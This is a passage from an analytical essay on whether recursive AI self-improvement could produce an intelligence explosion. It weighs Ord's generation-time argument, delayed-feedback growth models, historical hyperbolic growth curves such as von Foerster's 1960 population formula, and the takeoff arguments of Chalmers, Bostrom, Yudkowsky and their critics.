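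Ord and Davidson disagree less than it may seem, because Davidson asked whether software progress would keep accelerating, and Ord's result allows it to accelerate for a long time without becoming infinite. But part of Davidson's analysis assumes that training runs get shorter as the explosion approaches. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that keeps speeding up its own training, and Ord replies that training time would eventually reach a minimum.

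A three-month training run also sets a minimum cycle length only if continued progress requires new runs. If an AI could keep improving forever by rewriting its scaffold, the length of a training run would be irrelevant. Ord expects such quick loops to stall, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold might improve for a while, but the underlying model would stay the same. Ord's view is plausible, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

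### Models with a built-in delay

Some later work has taken up the point from Ord's August 2026 paper. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

Li and colleagues added a delay to a standard growth equation. In their model, the research workforce at any moment consists of the AI that existed a fixed time earlier, say three months, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the most advanced AI so far. They proved that any fixed delay removes the finite-time singularity, however high the research returns r. In the first three months, the workforce consists of AI that already exists, so it can make only finite progress. The same is true of every later three-month period, because its workforce is the AI produced in the period before.

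Growth in this model can still be very fast. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, an AI a thousand times as able as the first would be a million times as able 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as able after another 6.4 months. The proof does not cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback, so it leaves open the question of the quick loops.

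*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, gives a related limit. Burtsev's reproduction number is 1 at the threshold where gains in research ability just offset the growing difficulty of further progress. If this number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain in capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, can at most double every six months. A company that spends more on research can approach this limit but can't pass it without shortening the cycle.

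Burtsev also simulated several scenarios with the delay fixed at half a year. Without feedback, AI took 72 years to go from a level representing general human ability to one representing superintelligence. With the strongest feedback, it took 0.45 years, less than a single cycle. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so 0.45 years is not a forecast. But the simulation shows that a takeoff can be fast even if the cycle never gets shorter.

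Other recent models still treat feedback as instantaneous, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli defines an explosion as acceleration that sustains itself with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, and notes that defining it as a finite-time singularity would make no difference in this model. With a fixed delay, the two definitions would no longer be equivalent. This matters little for Tadepalli's main question, whether progress would keep accelerating, because in Li and colleagues' delayed model it still does whenever r is above 1.

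### Ceilings and phases

A floor under the generation time limits how fast ability can grow. Ord also lists several ceilings on how high it can go:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game in which the other side had a large enough advantage.
- **Resources.** A mind that could use a whole galaxy might surpass one confined to a single star, but spreading that far would take a very long time.
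- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make worse use of its computers than some other design would.
- **Data.** Training data contain little about many skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have limitations that stall the climb before it meets any other ceiling.

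Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop well short of the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions might stop at different levels. People sometimes assume that an explosion would end only at those limits, and then picture the result as practically omniscient.

Some of these limits can also rise. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current paradigm, which eventually ends the self-amplifying growth. A new architecture or training method raises the limit and can restart the growth, so there could be several bursts with slower periods between them.

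What happens once cycles reach their minimum length depends on what each one adds. If every cycle adds a fixed amount, ability rises in a straight line. If every cycle multiplies ability by the same factor, growth is exponential. Ord finds exponential growth at this stage quite plausible and sketches an explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at roughly today's kind of pace.
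2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A ceiling has little effect until ability gets near it, so people who saw only the earlier phases could easily miss it.

In the example with the one-month floor, the fast exponential phase begins at month 46.5. If the ceiling were about a million times the starting ability, AI would come close to it little more than a year later. If the ceiling were only 20 times the starting ability, growth would level off before the cycles shortened to one month, and the fast exponential phase would never begin.

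That phase also depends on Ord's assumption that each cycle multiplies ability by the same factor. In Li and colleagues' model, the factor keeps increasing, so growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed delay. The four phases are one reasonable possibility, and the theorem does not require them.

### When only the measure reaches infinity

The argument so far treats AI ability as a single number, and researchers disagree about what that number should measure. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord mentions, thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that needs less data or computing to reach the same skill is more intelligent. Many growth models avoid the question by tracking how much research an AI does for a given amount of computing. Ord says this really describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of mind needs less and less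 computing to run.

People who agree on what to measure may still choose different scales, such as Elo ratings or odds of winning in chess. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can go to infinity without the other, and the conclusion of his theorem is the same for any two such measures.

The average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite once an AI stops making mistakes, and its growth before that point can look like a runaway. Suppose an AI completes 90 per cent of its tasks and its success rate rises by one percentage point a month. The average starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, with a growth exponent p of 2, but the AI improved at a constant rate, with no feedback loop.

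Physicists have met the same problem. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists needed decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

An infinity of this kind could also appear in the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its time horizon is then about 6.6 hours. If the chance of failing falls to 5 per cent, the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 1 per cent it is 69 hours. At zero, the horizon is infinite.

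An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, however long the task. Ord points out that it might still be poor at learning continuously, learning from few examples or being creative. Another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computation. The horizon also measures the length of task an AI can handle, not how fast it works. Perfect reliability would not by itself let an AI train its successor sooner, so the generation time might not shrink.

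Tadepalli's model avoids some of this trouble by using time horizons, along with data on how long various tasks take people, to estimate how quickly the share of research tasks that AI can do is growing. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an infinite horizon would mean that AI could do every research task in the model. Progress would then depend on how much of this work the available computers could support.

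Computing efficiency could also go to infinity without AI becoming better than people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed in fields where no clear test separates good answers from bad ones.

### What a record of past cycles can show

A limited record of cycle lengths can't show whether growth will reach infinity, any more than measurements of smooth growth can. In the example with the one-month floor, an observer could watch five cycles, each half as long as the last, and have no sign that the sixth would break the pattern.

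Measurements near the borderline are also too imprecise to show whether growth can reach infinity. If the first cycle takes a year, the tenth takes 36.5 days when lengths shrink as 1/n, and 35.7 days when they shrink as 1/n^1.01. According to Ord's theorem, growth can reach infinity only with the shorter cycles, but no company could detect a difference of 20 hours between two research programmes. Ord therefore recommends asking how far and how quickly developers could shorten the cycle. Engineers may be able to judge this from the steps involved, even when the trend doesn't help.

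Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later training on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much time-consuming processes, such as training runs and experiments, slow their progress. Such reports would be more useful for estimating the speed of a takeoff than for settling whether growth could reach infinity.

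In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't think it would be safe even without one. If AI merely made AI research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A safety law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress.

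## Historical growth curves extended to infinity

Runaway growth sounds less strange to people who think growth has been speeding up for thousands of years. On this view, an intelligence explosion would continue an old pattern, and the curve of past growth might even show when to expect it. The best-known attempt to predict a date from such a curve is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

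### The population formula of 1960

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suspected that people were different because they can communicate. People can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The paper therefore lets the growth rate rise with the population N:

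(1/N) × dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is a hyperbolic curve, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which is infinite at the date t₀. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted best:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

In von Foerster and colleagues' formula, the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k, or about 2.01, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. The paper gives 44.5 per cent, but its equation yields 50. The population estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 30 years. For fun, they also ran it backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

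The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date is mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula's mid-year values, in billions, with the real figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

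| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.16 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.22 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The formula's prediction overtook the real population between 1993 and 1994 and was soon absurdly high. Even moving the infinity to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 27 billion people in 2025.

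### What broke the trend

The growth rate had departed from the trend long before 1993. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020. The formula gives a growth rate of only 1.6 per cent for 1963, but this rises to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.8 per cent in 2000. The real rate fell below the formula's in about 1975. By then the population was so far ahead of the curve that it took almost twenty more years to fall behind, so the forecast would have seemed to be doing well to anyone who checked only the totals.

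The main cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Cohen pointed out that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

The relationship between population size and population growth has reversed. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two year by year from 1800 to 2023. Until the late 1940s, a larger population went with faster growth, as the formula assumes. Since 1962, a larger population has gone with slower growth. The change came later in the regions with the lowest incomes and the highest fertility. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Global Issues, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024).

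Von Foerster and his co-authors would not have been surprised that the population never became infinite. Their forecast applied only if the population kept growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by keeping the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that critics who treat the date as a failed prophecy overlook how tongue-in-cheek the original paper was. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it doesn't support using the curve as a forecast.

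The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that the old data also fit a date around 2100 reasonably well if k is 1.17. The published margin of error assumes that the formula is right and measures only how well the data determine the date.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

The 1960 paper gave only a loose reason why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. Technology then improves at a rate of gN, where N is the population and g is research productivity per person.

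Kremer combined this with an old idea of Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can support. Better farming leads to more people, who soon eat up the gain, so income per person stays the same. Population therefore grows in step with technology:

(1/N) × dN/dt = gN/(1 − α)

Here α measures how strongly output responds to extra workers on the same land. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the growth exponent p is 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his co-authors found by fitting.

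Kremer's data run from one million BC to 1990. If the growth rate were exactly proportional to the population, the last column of this table would be constant.

| Year | Population in millions | Growth a year in the following period | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
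| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies only about threefold, while the growth rate rose 450-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960. But the rise was far from smooth. In Kremer's figures, the population did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded much of Asia, and it shrank in the fourteenth, during the Black Death.

A second test compares separate regions, so it does not depend on the shape of one curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from each other, and for thousands of years they could not share inventions. Kremer compared Eurasia and Africa, taken together, with the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The regions that began with more people had faster growth in technology and population, as the model predicts. But five regions make a small sample, and they differed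 in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

The ancient population figures are a weak point. Many of Kremer's come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects that the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy. If they gave a region more people because they thought its farming was advanced, a link between technology and population is partly built into the numbers.

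Estimates of ancient population are guesses, but they are good enough to show that growth accelerated. Suppose the true population in 10,000 BC was anywhere from 2 million to 8 million instead of 4 million. Average growth over the next ten thousand years would still have been only 0.031 to 0.044 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent in the 1960s. It is much harder to tell from such guesses whether growth followed a hyperbola with an exponent near 2 or some more irregular path.

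Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration should stop. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and incomes begin to rise. If people with high incomes choose smaller families, population growth then falls, and better technology no longer speeds it up.

Kremer considered a version in which research gets harder, with each invention adding a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of population. This makes p about 1.67, so the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

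### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil made a much broader claim in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that evolution, including technological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Better tools speed up the making of still better ones, and success attracts more resources, so even the rate of exponential growth tends to rise. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This figure requires counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800.

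His most famous chart plots major events, from the beginnings of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

Critics replied that Kurzweil had picked events that suited him. They also raised Schmidhuber's doubt about his own pattern, that people remember recent events better. The complaint about memory is more damaging. If someone picks one great event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and others from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps shrink tenfold each time and the points form a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

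In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered with a chart that combined fifteen lists of milestones, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about details but show the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but a poor one to the point about memory, since everyone who made the lists was looking back from about the same time. Some of the acceleration is surely real, because stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, but the chart can't show how much of it is due to people remembering recent events better.

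Measured quantities avoid most of this difficulty. Kurzweil reported that the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of the American population, while the World Wide Web took seven. By his figures, the amount of calculation a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Over that period, engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

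### Six series and two kinds of acceleration

In 2011 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested such trends statistically in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*. They compared how well an exponential curve and a hyperbolic one fit six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth in all six cases but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. This led them to ask whether the trends could last.

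The result supports Kurzweil's claim that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over the long run. It does not show that the doubling times were shrinking continuously, because a single change of pace can also make an exponential curve fit badly. If a technology doubles every ten years for half a century and every two years for the next half, it doubles 5 times in the first period and 25 times in the second. A single exponential with the same total growth would double 15 times in each, so a smoothly accelerating curve fits much better. Yet the technology sped up only once, and its record does not imply that it will speed up again.

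In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson found that a combination of three exponentials fitted estimates of world output over two million years. In each "mode", the economy doubles at a steady pace until a new way of life replaces or builds on the old one.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
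| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry, in Hanson's fit | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Industry, in Hanson's later writing | about 15 years | 61 times |

The fitted doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is much shorter than any doubling the world economy has achieved, which is a reason to prefer the later figure of 15 years. If a fourth growth mode brought a speed-up like one of the earlier ones, the economy would double every 22 to 90 days using the 15-year figure, or every 9 to 16 days using the 6.3-year figure. Hanson noted that output had grown a few hundredfold in each mode, and took this as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century.

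Growth at these rates would be fast enough for an AI takeoff within months, even without a finite-time singularity. An economy that doubles every 90 days grows about 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every 22 days grows about 100,000-fold, and one that doubles every nine days grows more than a trillionfold, which Earth's energy and raw materials could not support for long.

Hanson's pattern rests on only two transitions, so the range of possible speed-ups is little more than a guess. The figures for output in the distant past are also largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income, so the doubts about Kremer's data apply to them too. A series of exponentials and a single hyperbola can fit such rough numbers about equally well. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should already be rising steadily towards the singularity, but in Hanson's account decades of steady growth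 are normal before a sudden change, so the absence of acceleration today is not evidence against such a change.

### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, looked at much the same milestones as Kurzweil and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (Two of Kurzweil's fifteen lists were by Modis.) In nature, Modis argued, rapid growth is usually the first half of an S-curve. A population of rabbits on an island grows exponentially at first, slows as food runs short and levels off. The standard equation is

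dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M),

where M is the ceiling. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of M.

In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis used thirteen sets of milestones running from the Big Bang to the present. He assumed the milestones were equally important, so that a shorter gap between them meant a faster rise in complexity. An S-curve fitted the data better than an exponential, and it put the fastest growth at about the present day. Modis concluded that change would now slow down.

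Kurzweil accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, but expected a new one to take over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis replied that a chain of small S-curves can itself form one large S-curve. Both descriptions fit the past, so we can't tell from a chart of earlier technologies whether there will always be another to take over.

Modis's own forecast has the same weakness as the milestone charts, because if recent events crowd the list, change will always seem to be peaking now. An S-curve is also symmetrical, so if complexity is growing fastest today, the second half of the growth should take as long as the first. Modis inferred from this that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but a list of milestones that ends with the internet is weak evidence for that claim.

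It is also hard to predict from early data where an S-curve will level off. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 90 per cent of its initial value. Real data are seldom precise enough to show such a small drop, let alone to locate the ceiling from it. Modis has good reason to expect an S-curve eventually, but we can't tell from the general rule whether AI is near the bottom or the top of one.

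### How a real loop can lose a link

Population history is the most instructive of these cases because the loop was probably real. More people produced more ideas, and for thousands of years better technology allowed more people to live. The loop failed at one step, when richer societies stopped using their gains to raise larger families.

Nobody could have seen this weakness in world population totals in 1960, because population was still growing faster than the formula predicted. But birth rates in much of Europe had fallen for decades while incomes rose. A researcher who examined each link separately, including whether better technology still led to more births, would have had good reason to doubt the forecast before the trend ended.

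In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) suggested that AI might bring the singularity back. A company can buy computers and use them to run artificial researchers, without waiting for anyone to have children. The choice to have fewer children, which ended the population loop, would then no longer matter. But thousands of years of acceleration are weak evidence that an AI loop would keep going, because the old loop depended on farming and families, while the new one would depend on chips, electricity and how much each discovery helps with the next.

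## The argument for fast takeoff, premise by premise

The loop between population and ideas failed at a single link, so it makes sense to examine the links of an AI loop one at a time. Chalmers made this easier in 2010 by turning Good's brief statement into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step fails. The argument allows decades for each step, so it needs a further premise about speed to show that takeoff would last only months.

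### From human-level AI to AI far beyond it

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In outline, the argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

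It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Defeaters, such as a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest, stop people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that could prevent AI++, the argument would only show that AI++ will come unless something prevents it. Being unable to design anything better does not count as a defeater, so critics can still challenge the argument on that ground.

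Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as a decision not to go ahead. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might block the research. They agreed that it would not, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster.

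The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because parents cannot refine the process to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubted this, because learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task, after which further tuning does not improve them.

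The argument gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating one step. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers. If it and every later machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and was later mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

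### How quickly can the gains shrink?

The table shows what happens if the gains shrink at different rates. Human designers score 1, and an AI that scores 100 counts as far beyond human ability.

| Gain in each round | Score after 10 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 100 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.59 | 49 | No limit |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% … (each 1% smaller than the last) | 2.49 | 65 | About 17,000 |
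| 10%, 9%, 8.1% … (each 10% smaller) | 1.88 | Never | 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% … (each half the last) | 1.21 | Never | 1.21 |

The bottom row is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. The gains never stop, but they add up to only about 21 per cent. In a similar example from Walsh, an AI improves itself infinitely many times but never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

In the second row, the proportionality thesis is false because every gain is smaller than the last, yet the AI still gets far past 100. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't refute the argument. Chalmers allowed for this by noting that the thesis has to hold only until AI++ is reached. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which would be hard to judge from early results. After three rounds, the AI that will eventually reach 17,000 scores 1.33, and the one that will never reach 3 scores 1.30.

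Chalmers had little evidence about the size of the gains. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two objections. The first is that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it can't show that returns stay high. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that his machines could design anything. Both objections are sound, and they leave Chalmers's paper with almost no direct support for the proportionality thesis.

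Walsh draws a related distinction between doing a task well and getting better at it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners. This distinction is a good objection to expecting a takeoff from a translation or chess program. It is a weaker objection when the AI does AI research, because doing that task well means producing better AI.

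### The premise about speed

To justify "soon after", Chalmers added that machines beyond human level would run on hardware much faster than brains. In one of his illustrations, each machine takes two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so the 49 rounds needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence fit into four years.

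A limit on thinking speed would hardly change this. If the machines never got more than about a million times as fast as people, rounds 21 to 49 would still take only a minute each. But designing a successor also involves training and testing it. If this work made every round take at least a month, the 49 rounds would last seven and a half years.

A fast takeoff therefore needs a fourth premise:

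4. The rounds are short enough, given how much each one adds, for the whole climb to take months.

If each round of improvement adds 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain within a year requires rounds of about a week. If each adds 50 per cent, 12 rounds are enough, and each can last a month.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that greater intelligence does little to shorten a round of improvement when progress depends on experiments. In his model, an agent improves by testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent picks the best hypothesis more often and guesses less, but its tests take just as long. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time progresses at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and only about six times as fast if one hypothesis in 20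 is productive. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always chose the best available test finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in about 900 when each took 100.

Luuk's limit on the advantage follows from how he defines intelligence. His agents can choose well among tests, but they can't invent a quicker test or work out a result without running one, as human scientists sometimes do. His point about waiting for tests is harder to avoid, though he exempts purely digital fields, where tests can be very quick. AI research is largely digital, but it includes training runs that last for months, so it falls between his two cases.

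### Bostrom's formula and Yudkowsky's evidence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the series of machines with a rate, which Thorstad examines in detail:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If an AI does all the design work and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, the kind of growth depends entirely on recalcitrance.

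| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance … | Growth exponent p | Each doubling takes … |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2 | Half as long as the last |
| Stays the same | 1 | As long as the last |
| Doubles | 0 | Twice as long as the last |

Bostrom's best-known example uses the first row, but with people contributing too. At first they double the system's ability every 18 months by themselves. Once the system contributes as much as they do, and more as it improves, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Its ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. (This is the same equation that Moravec used for people and computers doing research together.)

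The example depends on recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises. Bostrom's evidence was that computing capacity had roughly doubled every 18 months, counting both hardware and software. If the effort behind this had stayed constant, each unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Bostrom also listed ways a new AI might improve quickly. Developers could simplify an emulated brain so that it ran faster, give an AI far more to read, or buy it more hardware. Finding a single missing insight might also be enough to cause rapid improvement.

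Thorstad accepts that developers could do the first three, but he sees no reason to think the improvements would be large enough or last long enough. He thinks the suggestion about a missing insight merely restates the hope. He also denies that the effort behind the growth of computing was constant.

Yudkowsky asked a similar question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much problem-solving ability an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second stage should have taken much longer than the first. Brains only quadrupled in size over the whole period, so better thinking did not require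 exponentially more hardware. Natural selection hardly changed in that time, whereas an AI that improved itself would get better at designing improvements as it went.

Yudkowsky considered an objection to this evidence. People have reached the moon and chimpanzees have not, but much of the difference comes from language, which lets billions of people build on each other's discoveries. A species can gain that advantage only once. He replied that people may have only just begun to benefit from it, since they teach each other slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs could copy whole skills from one to another.

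The fossil record also ends with human beings, so it can't show how hard the next improvements would be. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply just past the human level. That is a fair argument against a sharp rise, but growth can also level off without one, as it does when each gain is 10 per cent smaller than the last.

### What might slow the climb

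Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which is a stronger claim than Chalmers's conclusion. He considers it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of starting point because people choose different comparisons. A fast takeoff looks extraordinary next to ordinary inventions, but less so next to the rise of farming or industry, so he would rather argue about causes. Thorstad's demand is reasonable when somebody confidently predicts a fast takeoff, but somebody who gives it a one-in-ten chance needs much less evidence.

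Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving on schedule rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

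The best reply is that advances in AI also make the researchers better. The research needed to double chip capacity rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but capacity doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the engineers had run on their own chips and worked twice as fast after each doubling, every doubling would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the last, and the 18-fold rise would not have prevented a runaway. This is a version of Yudkowsky's argument about "folding in" Moore's law. It works only if a doubling of computing power raises research output by more than 14 per cent, and it leaves out the time needed to build chip factories. Researchers have to measure the comparable figures for AI software separately.

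Bottlenecks could also limit the speed-up. Speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times as fast, and Thorstad's examples of slow parts include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could put off such work and start with software and rented computers. This addresses most of Thorstad's examples, but not experiments that need more computing power than anyone can rent. Even a tenfold speed-up, though, would shorten five years of research to six months.

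The next objection is that hardware faces physical limits. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. The usual reply is that the final limits are far away. Yudkowsky wrote that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that thinking could go at least a million times faster, which would fit the time from Socrates to Turing into 21 hours. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) likewise argues that computers were far enough from the limits for a vast transformation to happen before they reached them.

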